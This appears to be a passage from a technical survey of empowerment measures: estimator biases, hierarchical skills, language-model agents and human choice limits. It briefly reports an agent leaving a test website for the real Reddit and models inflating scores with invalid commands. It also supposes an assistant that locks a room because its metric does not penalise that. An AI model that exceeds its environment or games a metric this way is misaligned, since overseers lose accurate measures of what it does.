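The agents in these experiments made at most a few dozen decisions in a row. Learning becomes much harder over longer horizons, because the agent has to work out which of its many actions led to the result. *Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) addresses this by building options out of other options.

At the bottom level, the robot learns to reach goals within a box around its current position. Each goal is a change in position, and the robot has at most n primitive actions to achieve it. The method also learns the size and location of the box, by maximising

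H(Z) + average of log q(Z | s₀, s_n),

where Z is the goal, drawn evenly from the box, and s_n is the state in which the robot stops. The first term rewards a large box. The second uses a bell curve around the robot's final position and is higher when the robot finishes close to its goal, so it penalises boxes that contain goals out of reach. Training alternates between the two. The robot practises reaching goals in and near the box, and the method then expands, shrinks or moves the box to match what the robot can do.

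The designer fixes the width σ of the bell curve, which acts as the smallest difference that counts. If the robot hits every goal exactly, each side of length w of the box contributes log₂(w / (σ√(2π))) bits.

At the next level, the actions are the goals of the level below. To reach a more distant goal, the robot chooses up to n intermediate goals, each inside the lower level's box at that point, and the lower level carries them out one by one. With k levels, the horizon is n^k primitive steps, but the robot never makes more than n decisions in a row at any level. For example, with three levels and n = 10, the horizon is 1,000 steps. Building action sequences in stages, by contrast, fixes every action in advance.

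The paper tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot called Ant and a two-legged one called Half Cheetah. The robots first learned skills without any reward. They then learned to use these skills to reach goals placed at random in an area the researchers had chosen, and were scored on how close they came.

The largest of these areas for Ant measured 800 by 800. The paper compares this with two earlier skill-learning methods, DIAYN at 4 by 4 and DADS at 30 by 30, though DADS covered its area only partly. The farthest goals took more than 13 minutes of movement to reach. The robot that solved this task had three levels of skills and a fourth level, the policy that used those skills to reach the goals.

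### How much of the gain comes from a longer horizon

The new area is 711 times the size of DADS's and 40,000 times the size of DIAYN's. If a robot could tell positions apart equally well in all three, these ratios would amount to 9.5 and 15.3 extra bits. But the square is only 27 times as wide as DADS's, so a robot moving at constant speed could cross it in 27 times as long. The longer horizon alone could therefore explain the whole 711-fold increase. Because the reachable area grows with the square of time, a longer horizon can add up to about 2 log₂ n bits per extra level on open ground, or 6.6 bits if n is 10. So we can't tell from the areas whether the new method estimates empowerment any better.

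The tests on small areas are better evidence for this. In these tests, robots with a single level of skills learned to reach the goals, while DIAYN, DADS and a third method, HIDIO, solved neither of the two tasks. The paper attributes the difference to the reward. At the start of training, all of a robot's skills lead to nearly the same places. The earlier methods reward a skill for being recognisable from its result, so they give little guidance until the skills begin to lead to different places. A reward for finishing near a specific goal gives guidance from the beginning. The researchers confirmed that the skills in the DIAYN runs did not become more specialised over time.

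But some of the methods being compared estimate different quantities. HIDIO trains skills to be recognisable from the last action and the state it leads to, while DADS trains them to be recognisable from the whole series of states. A skill that does well on either measure may be poor at reaching a particular end point.

The paper also found that performance improved when the robot went from one level of skills to two, and again from two to three. Each new level both lengthens the horizon and divides a long task into short ones, so these results combine the two effects. Separating them would require giving a robot with one level as many primitive steps as a robot with three.

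In theory, with the same number of steps and the same outcomes, a perfectly trained robot without levels would have at least as much empowerment as one with them, because levels only restrict a robot to goals inside the boxes. Any advantage the hierarchy has over the same number of steps must therefore come from easier learning. This helps a robot that has to learn, but it doesn't mean that a person gains control when a modeller describes her actions in levels.

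### Limits of the method and later work

The goal space has to be a box of reachable states. The box won't expand if the states next to it are out of reach, so the method can't handle a maze or a goal space made of camera images. It also has trouble when only some combinations of values are reachable. For example, the box may not grow to include a new position if the robot can reach it at only some of the speeds in the box.

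In all the experiments, the goals covered only the position of the robot's torso (two coordinates for Ant and one for Half Cheetah). The empowerment measure therefore leaves out the ability to turn around, lift a leg or hold an object. The method also needs a model of the world that can simulate what happens when a lower level pursues each goal. The simulator provided this model in the experiments, but a robot in an unfamiliar house would not have one.

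Ji and colleagues have since removed some of these restrictions. In their method, skills correspond to directions on a learned map instead of points in a box, and the agent learns from its own experience without a ready-made model of the world. A classifier identifies skills from their outcomes, and how reliably it does so gives a lower bound on closed-loop empowerment in the starting state. A second policy learns to move the agent to states where this estimate is high, and the agent carries out a skill from there.

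The results depended strongly on which outcomes the researchers counted. When they counted all 42 coordinates of a four-legged robot and a ball in an arena, the robot walked to the middle of the arena, from which its skills spread out in different directions. When they counted only the position of the ball, the robot walked to the ball and kicked it in different directions. In another test, they counted the positions of three blocks, and a robot gripper moved close to the blocks and knocked them around.

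Agents trained with two earlier methods that use fixed action sequences did much worse. In the arena they often barely moved, and the gripper didn't stay near the blocks. These methods also estimate empowerment differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from responding to events. In the survival game, the new agent typically completed seven or eight of the 22 achievements without being rewarded for them. The best earlier agent trained without external rewards completed about 5.5 after the same amount of training.

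The new method has only one level of skills, so its horizon depends on the random stopping time and doesn't grow as n^k. When the researchers counted all 42 coordinates and trained the classifier to take the starting state into account, the wider choice of outcomes also brought back the older problem of skills that differ only in tiny movements.

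## Errors that estimation methods add

Most of the calculations so far have used known transition probabilities. Nobody has these for a real person or a complicated simulation, so a modeller has to estimate empowerment from recorded behaviour. Splitting or merging states changes the error in the estimate as well as the true value. An estimate can rise by more than two bits when the modeller divides the states more finely, even if the person controls nothing.

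### Tables of counts

The simplest method is to count how often each outcome follows each action, convert the counts to frequencies and calculate the mutual information from them. When outcomes are noisy, the result is usually too high. Suppose ten buttons do nothing and the outcome is random. By chance, some outcomes will follow one button more often than another, and the calculation treats this difference as information.

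The size of the error follows from a known flaw in estimates of uncertainty. A small sample looks less varied than its source, so with N samples the estimated uncertainty about a variable with m possible values is too low by about (m − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits. Mutual information equals H(A) + H(S) − H(A, S). The last term has the largest error, because there are |A| × |S| possible pairs of action and state. Combining the three errors gives

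bias ≈ (|A| − 1)(|S| − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits,

where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. With 10 actions, 100 states and 1,000 samples, the estimate is about 0.64 bits too high. If the modeller merges the 100 states into 10, the bias falls to about 0.06 bits. The buttons have no effect in either case, so the merger has removed only error.

The table shows the average estimate for ten useless buttons and 1,000 samples, if all outcomes are equally likely. The formula works well when each action-state pair has several samples. With 100 states, there is only one sample per pair on average, and the formula's result is already somewhat too low. With 1,000 states, it gives 6.49 bits, which is impossible because ten actions can carry at most 3.32 bits.

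| Outcome states | Bias by the formula (bits) | Actual average estimate (bits) | True value (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 6.49 | 2.59 | 0 |
| So many that none occurs twice | – | 3.32 | 0 |

In the last row, every outcome occurs once, so each appears to identify the button pressed before it. Maximising over the action probabilities makes the error worse, because the maximum for the estimated table is at least as high as the value at the observed action frequencies.

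More data reduces the bias. Reducing it to 0.01 bits takes about 64,000 samples with 100 states, but about 5,800 with 10. A modeller can also estimate the bias and subtract it. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses such a correction, due to Panzeri and Treves, and reports very small errors because its samples far outnumber its categories. A modeller can also check for error by shuffling the recorded actions among the samples and repeating the calculation. Shuffling breaks any real link between actions and outcomes, so any value that remains is error. This problem does not arise in a deterministic world, where trying each action once shows exactly where it leads.

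Splitting the starting states can have the opposite effect. If the modeller calculates a separate value for each starting state and the agent visits each state only once, the data contain one action and one outcome per state. The estimate is then zero, however much control the agent has.

### Predicting the action from the outcome

Counting fails when states are camera images or pages of text, because almost none of them occur twice. Many methods instead train a model to identify the option from the final state, as Variational Intrinsic Control does. Let p(Ω) be the probability that the agent picks option Ω, and q(Ω | s_f) the probability that the model gives this option after seeing the final state s_f. Averaged over many trials, the increase in the log probability of the correct option is a lower bound on the mutual information:

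average of [log₂ q(Ω | s_f) − log₂ p(Ω)] ≤ I(Ω; s_f).

The two sides are equal if the model's probabilities are exactly right. Otherwise the estimate falls short by the average divergence between the true probabilities and the model's.

If a person has four options and each always takes her to a different room, her choice carries 2 bits. If a model that infers her option from the room always gives the correct option a probability of 0.7, the estimate is 2 + log₂ 0.7 = 1.49 bits. If it gives every option a probability of 0.25, the estimate is 0. If it favors a wrong option and gives the correct one only 0.1, the estimate is −1.32 bits, although mutual information can't be negative. The person has the same control in all three cases.

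The bound also assumes that the modeller tests the prediction model on fresh data. A large network can memorise its training samples, which may make the estimate too high. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) shows estimates that start below the true value and rise during training as the networks fit finer details of the data. The paper suggests checking the estimate on separate data after each pass through the training data to decide when to stop.

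With thirty options, as in the experiment by Gregor and colleagues, the estimate can't exceed 4.91 bits, so it would always fall short of the 6.64 bits of the person in the house. Dividing each square into 100 parts would double her true empowerment to 13.29 bits if she could choose among the parts, but the estimate still couldn't exceed 4.91 bits.

An estimate can also be near its ceiling when the agent has very little useful control. Božić, Tadić and Nikolić (2022), in *Intrinsically motivated option learning*, trained the simulated Half Cheetah robot using DIAYN with 50 options, which set the ceiling at 5.64 bits. The prediction model learned to distinguish the options well, but none of them produced useful movement. The robot held different fixed poses, sometimes on its back, much like the four-legged robot trained with similar methods. The same method worked on two simpler machines,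 where losing balance ended the trial, which ruled out the easy poses.

### Comparing a limited number of samples

Contrastive methods avoid calculating probabilities directly. The modeller takes K recorded pairs of action and outcome, and a network scores how well each outcome fits a given action. The network has to pick out the outcome that really followed the action from among all K. With no skill it assigns each a probability of 1/K, and with perfect skill it assigns the correct one a probability of 1. The usual estimate, called InfoNCE, is

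log₂ K + average of log₂ (probability assigned to the correct outcome).

A contrastive estimate that compares K samples at a time can never exceed log₂ K bits, because it equals log₂ K plus an average log probability, which is at most zero. With 256 samples, the ceiling is 8 bits. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) shows that once the true value passes the ceiling, the shortfall grows as the true value does. In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, the ceiling was 7 bits, and the estimate stayed near 7 when the true value was 8. Another estimator, SMILE, gave values well above the true one when it was trained for too long.

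The estimate falls short even when the true empowerment does not exceed the ceiling. For the person who can choose any of four rooms, a network might compare four samples at a time. If the correct outcome is "kitchen", each of the other three samples has a one in four chance of also being "kitchen". The network can't tell identical outcomes apart, so it has to divide its probability among them. The best possible estimate is therefore 1.32 bits instead of 2, though it rises to 1.97 bits with 64 samples.

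*Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi et al., 2025) concludes that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information, because it never reaches the true value with a finite number of samples. That conclusion holds, but the paper puts the highest possible InfoNCE estimate for a true value of 2 bits at 1.19 bits with 4 samples and 1.93 bits with 64, and the estimates in the four-room example exceed both figures.

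The shortfall matters most when a modeller compares situations. The next table uses the earlier example of the person locked in one room of the house, with the assumption that a perfectly trained network compares 256 samples at a time.

| How the modeller divides the floor | True gain from unlocking the door (bits) | Estimate, locked in (bits) | Estimate, door open (bits) | Estimated gain (bits) |
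|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 2 | 0 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| 100 squares | 2 | 4.57 | 6.33 | 1.76 |
| Every square cut into 100 | 2 | 7.90 | 7.97 | 0.07 |

With the finest division, the estimate is already close to its ceiling before the door opens, so it has almost no room to rise. An assistant that relied on this estimate would have little reason to unlock the door. With the same fine division, an estimate based on a table of counts from a noisy world would tend to overestimate control instead.

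Estimates can also lack properties that true empowerment always has. Merging outcomes never raises true empowerment, and an independent torch always adds exactly 1 bit. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, tested whether neural network estimators of mutual information satisfy the corresponding properties, and found that existing ones did not. They also proved that the variance of some of these estimators can grow exponentially with the true mutual information.

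Switching to another method doesn't reliably solve the problem. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, compared three broad classes of estimator on synthetic data and real images. Each class, including methods that use distances between neighbouring samples and need little computation, performed best in some tests.

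### What a sample can certify

A modeller might want a guarantee such as "this person has at least 20 bits". McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove a limit on any such guarantee. They consider every method that turns N samples into a lower bound and is right at least 99% of the time, whatever the true probabilities are. With at least 50 samples, the bound will, with a probability of at least 96%, be no higher than

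2 ln N + 5 nats, or about 2 log₂ N + 7.2 bits.

A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms and equals 1.44 bits. The limit is 27 bits for 1,000 samples and 47 bits for a million. Certifying 100 bits would require at least about 90 trillion samples.

The proof uses the same idea as the birthday paradox. In a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, even though there are 365 possible birthdays. Repeats become likely once the number of samples approaches the square root of the number of equally likely outcomes. If N samples contain no repeats, there may be only about N² possible outcomes or vastly more, and the samples can't distinguish these cases. A lower bound on the uncertainty about the outcome must hold in both cases, so it can't be much higher than log N², which is 2 log N. Since mutual information can't exceed that uncertainty, the same limit applies to lower bounds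 on mutual information.

This limit doesn't affect a measurement of the house, because even with 50 samples the limit would be 18 bits. It matters when the modeller counts very fine outcomes or whole paths. Sixteen single steps on the open grid gave 37.15 bits when every path counted as a separate outcome, and certifying that figure would take at least 32,000 samples. The limit applies only to methods that assume nothing about the world. A modeller who knows that steps never fail can calculate the value exactly without samples, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption.

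McAllester and Stratos suggest giving up the guaranteed lower bound when the value is large. They estimate the uncertainty about the outcome with and without knowledge of the action, and subtract one from the other. The result could be too high or too low, but the method doesn't impose an upper limit on it.

### Agents that read and write text

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) applies contrastive estimation to language models that act in games and on websites. A state is the underlying situation, such as the positions of an agent and some boxes, but the estimator receives only a text description of it. An action is a single instruction, such as "Move Left" or a click on a link. The outcome is the situation a random number of steps later, with the agent acting as usual in between. The study therefore measures effective empowerment,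 averaged over the states the agent visits.

The method, EELMA, converts each text into a list of 32 numbers. It scores how well a later observation fits the current observation alone, and how well it fits the current observation and action together. It then estimates what the action adds by subtracting the first score from the second and averaging over the data. Training compares 256 samples at a time, which limits the objective used to learn each score to 8 bits. The estimates are far lower, mostly below 1 bit.

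Contrastive training also doesn't fix the absolute level of the scores, which is a greater concern, because adding the same amount to all the scores for one action changes none of the comparisons. Song and colleagues acknowledge that these offsets may not cancel in the subtraction, but expect them to vanish as the number of samples compared grows. Work by Ryu and colleagues gives reason to doubt this, because the objective leaves the offsets undetermined however many samples it compares. Their remedy adds a case in which none of the K samples is correct, so the network must also learn the level.

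Song and colleagues checked the method in two games. One was a five-by-five grid where boxes either enclosed the agent, left it a route out or could be moved. The other was the Tower of Hanoi with four disks and three rods, which allows 81 arrangements. The method ranked individual states much as direct counting did, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. But the counts also came from recorded behaviour, so the reference values calculated from them have the upward bias described above. If an agent with no real control visited a state 100 times, used four actions there and could end up in any of 20 states, counting would give about 0.4 bits. That is more than the average reference values, which were 0.134 bits in the grid and 0.295 bits in the Tower of Hanoi.

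Next, a language model rephrased the descriptions, so the same position could appear as many different sentences. This effectively splits every state without changing the game.

| Average estimate (bits) | Grid | Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, fixed format | 0.134 | 0.295 |
| Counting, rephrased | 0.011 | 0.082 |
| EELMA, fixed format | 0.149 | 0.223 |
| EELMA, rephrased | 0.155 | 0.025 |

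The counting estimate fell sharply in both games, probably because most starting descriptions became unique, leaving a single action for each. EELMA still worked well in the grid because its text encoder places different descriptions of the same position close together. In the Tower of Hanoi, though, its average estimate fell by almost 90%, to below the counting result.

Song and colleagues nevertheless describe EELMA as robust to rephrasing, and report that its typical error per state in the Tower of Hanoi fell from 0.158 to 0.127 bits. That is hard to reconcile with an average 0.27 bits below the reference, because a typical error of this kind can't be smaller than the average error over the same states. The two figures must come from different data or weight the states differently. They acknowledge in the appendix that performance declines in this game.

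The choice of encoder also affects the error. On the rephrased grid, three encoders gave typical errors between 0.034 and 0.054 bits, and the smallest encoder did best. Encoders left unchanged had roughly twice the error of those given light additional training, while heavier training made the estimation collapse.

### Web pages, error messages and passwords

The researchers then tested older models such as GPT-4o and o3 on WebArena, a set of copies of real websites. States were descriptions of web pages, and actions were clicks, typing and similar commands. On three of the four sites, agents with higher estimates tended to earn more reward, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94, but there was no clear relationship on the shopping site. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was 0.39, which could arise by chance about one time in seven.

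Some of the misleading results probably have causes other than estimation error. One model left the copy of Reddit used for testing in 43 of 106 attempts, often for the real Reddit. It reached many different pages, which raised its empowerment score, but it did poorly at its tasks. In a customer-service test for a retailer, smaller models scored higher because they invented many invalid commands, each of which produced a different error message. The models did determine which message appeared, and the researchers had treated each message as a separate outcome, so a perfect estimator would also have counted this as control.

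A test with passwords showed estimation error. An agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in to a shop's administration panel. Typing valid details scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. The true value can't be negative, so the score for invalid details must be at least 0.094 bits too low, which is about a third of the score for valid details. It still makes sense that valid details scored higher, since logging in gives access to much more of the site. The result supports using the method to flag important actions, as the authors suggest, but it doesn't support reading the scores as amounts of control.

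### Estimation in large environments

*Scaling Empowered Agents*, published in October 2026, estimates empowerment in larger worlds than earlier methods could handle, including the survival game. Ji and colleagues train their skill classifier contrastively and average the result over eight randomly chosen skills. In theory, this gives a lower bound on the effective empowerment of the learned skills, and therefore on potential empowerment. In the final stage of training, the calculation compares each skill with 1,023 others, so the estimate cannot exceed 10 bits.

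The method estimates a lower bound on empowerment only when it includes a correction that also discourages exploration. The researchers therefore leave the correction out for the first 30% of training and then phase it in. In the survival game, leaving it out permanently gave the best behaviour, with more than nine achievements, but the resulting number was no longer an estimate of empowerment. Using the correction from the start led to far fewer achievements. The proof that training improves the bound also assumes a perfect classifier, which the researchers say they don't have in practice.

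Higher estimates didn't always mean more control. The researchers replaced their restricted classifier with a more flexible one, which could distinguish skills by smaller details. When they counted all 42 coordinates of the robot and the ball, the estimates rose, but the robot no longer walked to the middle of the arena. They guarded against this problem partly by adding noise to the classifier's inputs, so that tiny movements didn't count. In the survival game, by contrast, the estimates from one version of the classifier collapsed while the agent continued to do well.

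The choice of method can also change which states score highest. In a simple pendulum test, the Gaussian method of Zhao and colleagues identified the upright position as the highest-scoring state, but an older method that predicts action sequences from outcomes did not. In the larger environments, the older method's estimates were very high at the start of training and then unstable.

Ji and colleagues warn that the sizes of estimates from different methods can't be compared, and they also judge their agents by behaviour, such as the robot's distance from the ball. Comparisons within a single trained system are safer because the counted outcomes, the classifier and the ceiling stay the same. This holds, for example, when the estimate rises as the robot approaches the ball.

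## How many alternatives a person can really choose between

Even with perfect data, a modeller has to decide what belongs in a person's repertoire, the set of actions and options the person can actually select and carry out. The designer of a simulated agent can write this list down, but nobody has such a list for a person. Adding to the repertoire never lowers measured empowerment, so the modeller's decision affects how much control the person appears to have.

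### Four repertoires for one person

Suppose the person is locked in one room of the house, which has 25 squares. A keypad beside the door takes a four-digit code that she doesn't know. The code is on a note in a drawer, and she has ten minutes. If each square counts as a state, the modeller could assign her any of these repertoires.

| Repertoire | Can she get out? | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
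| Everything physically possible | Yes, by pressing the right digits | 6.64 |
| Everything she could learn in ten minutes | Yes, by finding the note | 6.64 |
| Everything she knows how to do now | No, except by a very lucky guess | 4.64 |
| The four squares she would think of in time | No | 2 |

The standard calculation counts every action sequence that is physically possible. If a person doesn't know the code to a locked door, the calculation still counts opening it among her options, because one of the possible sequences enters the correct code. This method needs evidence only about the world, not about the person, but it can greatly overstate her empowerment. For example, a novice and an expert at the same piano get the same score because both have fingers that could make every movement in a sonata.

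Counting what people already know how to do gives the two pianists different empowerment, but only if the outcome is a whole piece played from start to finish. A novice who knows four tunes then has 2 bits, and an expert who knows 256 pieces has 8. If the outcome is the next key struck, both can choose any of the 88 keys, so each has 6.46 bits. This method works less well for the locked room. The person knows how to open drawers and press buttons, and could be out in ten minutes, but the method doesn't count escape among her options.

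The argument for including what she could learn comes from Gregor and colleagues, who write that an agent should aim for the states where it expects to have the most control after learning, not the states where its current abilities give it the most. But a repertoire that includes learning needs a time limit. Even without the note, she could try all 10,000 codes in up to 14 hours, at five seconds each. In ten minutes she could try only 120, with a 1.2% chance of success. Similarly, the novice could learn the sonata if she had ten years.

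The narrowest repertoire contains only the options a person would think of in time. An option is no use to someone if it doesn't occur to her, and a person who knows the code may forget it in a fire. But people often overlook options they could easily use, and this repertoire leaves those out.

The choice also determines what an assistant gains by helping. Telling her the code adds 2 bits to her score if the modeller counts only what she knows how to do now, but nothing if the modeller counts everything physically possible, because her score then already includes the open door. An assistant scored the second way would gain nothing by teaching or informing people.

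In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) criticise standard empowerment for ignoring people's limited rationality. Their measure counts attainable goals using a model of how people actually behave, which the modeller still has to supply.

### A limit on the information used in choosing

Instead of shortening the list, a modeller can limit how precisely the person chooses from it. This approach is called information-theoretic bounded rationality. Let W be whatever guides her choice, such as the square she would like to stand on. The mutual information I(W; A) then measures how much of W her action reflects. If she can use at most R bits in choosing, her limited empowerment is

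E_R(s) = max I(W; S′ | s), subject to I(W; A | s) ≤ R.

The quantity to maximise is I(W; S′) rather than I(A; S′), because otherwise random behaviour would escape the limit. Someone who draws one of the 100 squares from a hat and walks there sends 6.64 bits from action to outcome, but her wishes play no part in it. Her wishes affect the outcome only through her action, so the data-processing inequality gives

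E_R(s) ≤ min(R, E(s)).

A person who can choose between only k plans has at most log₂ k bits of empowerment, however finely the modeller divides the floor. With eight plans, she has at most 3 bits, whether the floor has 100 squares or a million. This limit stops empowerment from growing without end as the squares shrink, even in a world without noise.

A modeller can't decide whether to count squares or rooms as outcomes just from how many alternatives a person can choose between. With eight plans, unlocking the door adds nothing to measured empowerment if the outcomes are squares, just as with the limit of 16 action sequences, but it still adds 2 bits if they are rooms.

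A limit of this kind can also lead people to settle the general question before the details. Genewein and colleagues explained such choices in 2015 using the trade-off between reward and information. In the house example, suppose she has one target square in mind, and each of the 100 squares is equally likely to be the target. Ending in the right room earns 1 point, and ending on the exact square earns another 0.2. The best way to use limited information is to pick each square with a probability proportional to e^(βU), where U is the points it would earn and β is higher when she can use more information.

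| Information used (bits) | Right room | Right square |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 1% |
| 1 | 81% | 5% |
| 2 | 99% | 12% |
| 3 | 100% | 42% |
| 4 | 100% | 63% |

She uses almost all of the first two bits to choose the room, and the rest to choose the square. These layers come from how points are awarded rather than from the walls. If only the exact square earned points, the best use of two bits would put her on the right square 45% of the time but in the right room only 58% of the time. The modeller therefore has to know which differences matter to a person to find the natural layers of her choices.

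### Ten bits per second

Psychologists have measured how much information people's behaviour carries, which could supply a value for R. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reviews such measurements from most of a century and arrives at about 10 bits per second.

One of their examples is an expert typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or ten keystrokes a second at five characters per word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the rate is about 10 bits per second. This figure is more useful here because the typist doesn't choose the words. The manuscript takes the place of W, and the rate measures how much of its information reaches the keys each second.

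Mental feats give similar results. A champion who solved a Rubik's cube blindfolded first inspected it for 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second. A record holder who memorised the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in 17.7 bits per second.

At 10 bits per second, the person in the house needs only 0.66 seconds to specify one of 100 squares, so the limit hardly matters there. It matters much more at the piano, where a model that lets a player strike any of 88 keys ten times a second gives 64.6 bits per second, more than six times what people seem able to direct. Some people are limited mainly by how fast they can carry out a choice. Zheng and Meister cite a brain implant that decodes intended handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second.

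The figure of 10 bits per second is too rough to use as a constant in an empowerment calculation. The rates that Zheng and Meister list run from 4.9 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. They ask why behaviour carries about 100 million times less information than the senses take in, and a tenfold spread matters little for that question. But the number of alternatives grows exponentially with bits. Over one second, 5 bits allow 32 alternatives and 50 bits allow about a million billion.

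Many of the rates also come from champions. The 168,000 volunteers in a study that The New York Times (2024) describes typed 51 words a minute on average, which is 4.25 bits per second by the same calculation.

These rates depend on granularity, as empowerment does. Speech carries about 39 bits per second if researchers count sounds but about 13 if they count words, according to figures collected in *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025). Zheng and Meister ignore how hard a typist hits each key because it doesn't change the text. That is reasonable for typing, but the force of a keystroke matters a great deal in piano playing. Researchers can use the task to decide which differences to count, but a general measure of a person's control isn't tied to a particular task.

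Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, objected in The New York Times that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He said that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate". He accepted the argument for conscious tasks and memories.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, offers a way to reconcile these views. Someone turning a Rubik's cube makes a few decisions a second about which face to turn. Each turn also involves many fine adjustments of grip and joints, but these serve a decision the person has already made. An option has the same structure. "Walk to the kitchen" is one choice, and the rule inside it handles balance. The lower rate is therefore more relevant for counting what a person can choose between. Jiang adds that these measurements all come from behaviour through a natural body, so they don't rule out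 a faster stream of plans inside the brain.

*Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* recounts Hick's 1952 finding that reaction time rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of choices. Zheng and Meister put the information rate in such experiments at about 5 bits per second, so each doubling of the alternatives adds about 0.2 seconds. A modeller could use this to estimate how many familiar alternatives a person can choose between before a deadline. But Hick gave his subjects the alternatives in advance, so his experiment doesn't show how many a person would think of in a locked room.

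### How people simplify a task

Research on planning provides some evidence about which alternatives people consider. In a 2022 study by Ho and colleagues, people had to find their way around obstacles in a simple grid. *A space of goals* cites the study as evidence that people plan with a simplified mental picture of their surroundings. That finding could help a modeller decide which details to leave out, but a person may well simplify the same house differently when looking for food than when looking for a way out.

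People also divide long tasks into shorter ones. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, propose that people pick subgoals that make planning require less computation. In their model, the chosen subgoals minimise the number of steps in a route plus the time an algorithm needs to find it, averaged over all possible trips.

The researchers tested the model on 806 people, each of whom learned one of 30 small networks of eight connected places. The places were arranged at random around a circle, so distance on the screen did not help participants find the route. During a trip, participants saw only the connections from their current place. After 30 longer trips mixed with short ones, they answered questions about which places they would use as subgoals.

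Of the theories based on what subgoals are for, the model that includes the computation needed for planning predicted the answers best when its algorithm checked short routes before longer ones. A simpler rule, which picks the places that lie on the largest number of shortest routes, predicted them even better. In the four-room house, this rule would favour the doorways.

These results could help a modeller decide which options to list, but they depend heavily on what people reported. When several routes were equally short, people's routes passed through their reported subgoal 75.4% of the time, compared with 70.5% for routes chosen at random from the same set. The instructions also suggested that subgoals might help.

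Subgoals also don't show how many destinations a person can choose between. A doorway is a useful subgoal on the way to the kitchen, but it is rarely where someone wants to end up. In the experiment, each trip ended only when the participant reached the destination, so with enough time people could reach all eight places, which gives 3 bits of empowerment with or without subgoals.

Planning ability matters more when time is short. In the second half of the training, participants took the shortest route on 79% of the longer trips, and on average they used 20% more steps than necessary. A model that allows just enough steps for the shortest route and assumes people always find it would therefore overstate their control.

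*A space of goals* gives a practical reason for subgoals. Mountaineers in poor visibility sometimes aim to one side of their destination. If they are looking for a bridge, they can aim well to the left of it, so that they know to turn right when they reach the river. The route is longer, but they need less information to follow it.

*Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources* examines how far ahead people plan. When each step offers two branches, looking d steps ahead means comparing 2ᵈ paths, each requiring d additions, so four steps take 64 additions and five take 160. Participants traded how far they looked ahead against how often they recalculated, as if they could do only a fixed number of calculations per step. A modeller could use such a limit to set how many steps ahead a person can choose deliberately. The limit probably would not apply directly in a familiar house, where a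 person can walk to the kitchen without comparing paths.

### What people have tried and what they could try

In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) calculated empowerment from people's own experience. They had 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 play Crafter, a survival game in which players collect materials and make tools. The researchers set no goal and showed no score, and players could stop at any time within 20 minutes. On average, the adults took over 2,700 actions and the children over 1,300.

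For each player, the researchers counted how often each action led to each next state. They used the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to calculate one-step empowerment in every state, and added up the results. To get enough data per state, they merged states so that each recorded only what the player was facing, what the player was carrying and any improvement in health, food, water or energy. They also left out movement. They acknowledge that the results are sensitive to these choices.

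Among both adults and children, players with higher total empowerment also achieved more in the game. This is weaker evidence that people seek empowerment than it may appear, because the total is a sum over states. Making a new tool puts the player in new states, which can raise both the total and the achievement score. The study also did not compare players with an agent trained to increase empowerment.

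A 2023 study by Brändle and colleagues, summarised by Lidayan and colleagues, provides more direct evidence. Adults playing an alchemy game tried to create elements that increased the number of reactions available to them. This suggests that people do value having more options, at least in a game that defines each element and reaction for them. In a house, the modeller has to decide what counts as a separate option.

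Lidayan and colleagues call their measure "experienced empowerment" because it depends on what each player has tried. They treat an untried action as equally likely to lead to any state. The measure is therefore zero in a state where the player has tried nothing. If she has tried one action there and it always had the same result, the untried actions together count as almost one more alternative, because they are assumed to lead nearly always to a different state from the one she has seen. Her empowerment is then close to 1 bit, whether the untried actions would actually do nothing or open ten different doors.

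A measure based on habits would also ignore options that a person could easily take up. Suppose she uses only three of the four rooms in her house. If the modeller counts only those three, her empowerment is 1.58 bits, and locking the fourth room doesn't change it. If the modeller counts all four, her empowerment is 2 bits, and locking the fourth room lowers it by 0.42 bits. An assistant scored on the habit-based measure could therefore lock the spare room without penalty, and she would then have no chance to start using it.

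Counting what she could learn by a deadline avoids this problem, but the modeller has to predict how quickly she would learn. With a one-hour deadline, her repertoire includes the spare room and the note in the drawer, but not the sonata. If the house is on fire and she has one minute, her repertoire may not include the note either.

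## Counting attainable goals instead of states

Even with a correct list of what a person can do, the modeller must still decide whether to count rooms or squares as outcomes. One proposal is to count a difference between two outcomes only if some goal depends on it. Under this rule, the angle of a picture counts only if someone could want the picture straight. A millimetre's difference in the width of a key still counts, because it can determine whether the key opens a lock.

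Heitzig and Potham turn this idea into a measure they call individual power. They treat a goal as the set of all states in which the person has what she wanted. The goal "be in the kitchen" includes every state in which she is on one of the 25 kitchen squares, whatever the weather or the setting of the dial in her pocket. An assistant that uses the measure estimates how likely she would be to attain each goal on a list if she pursued it.

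### From capability to individual power

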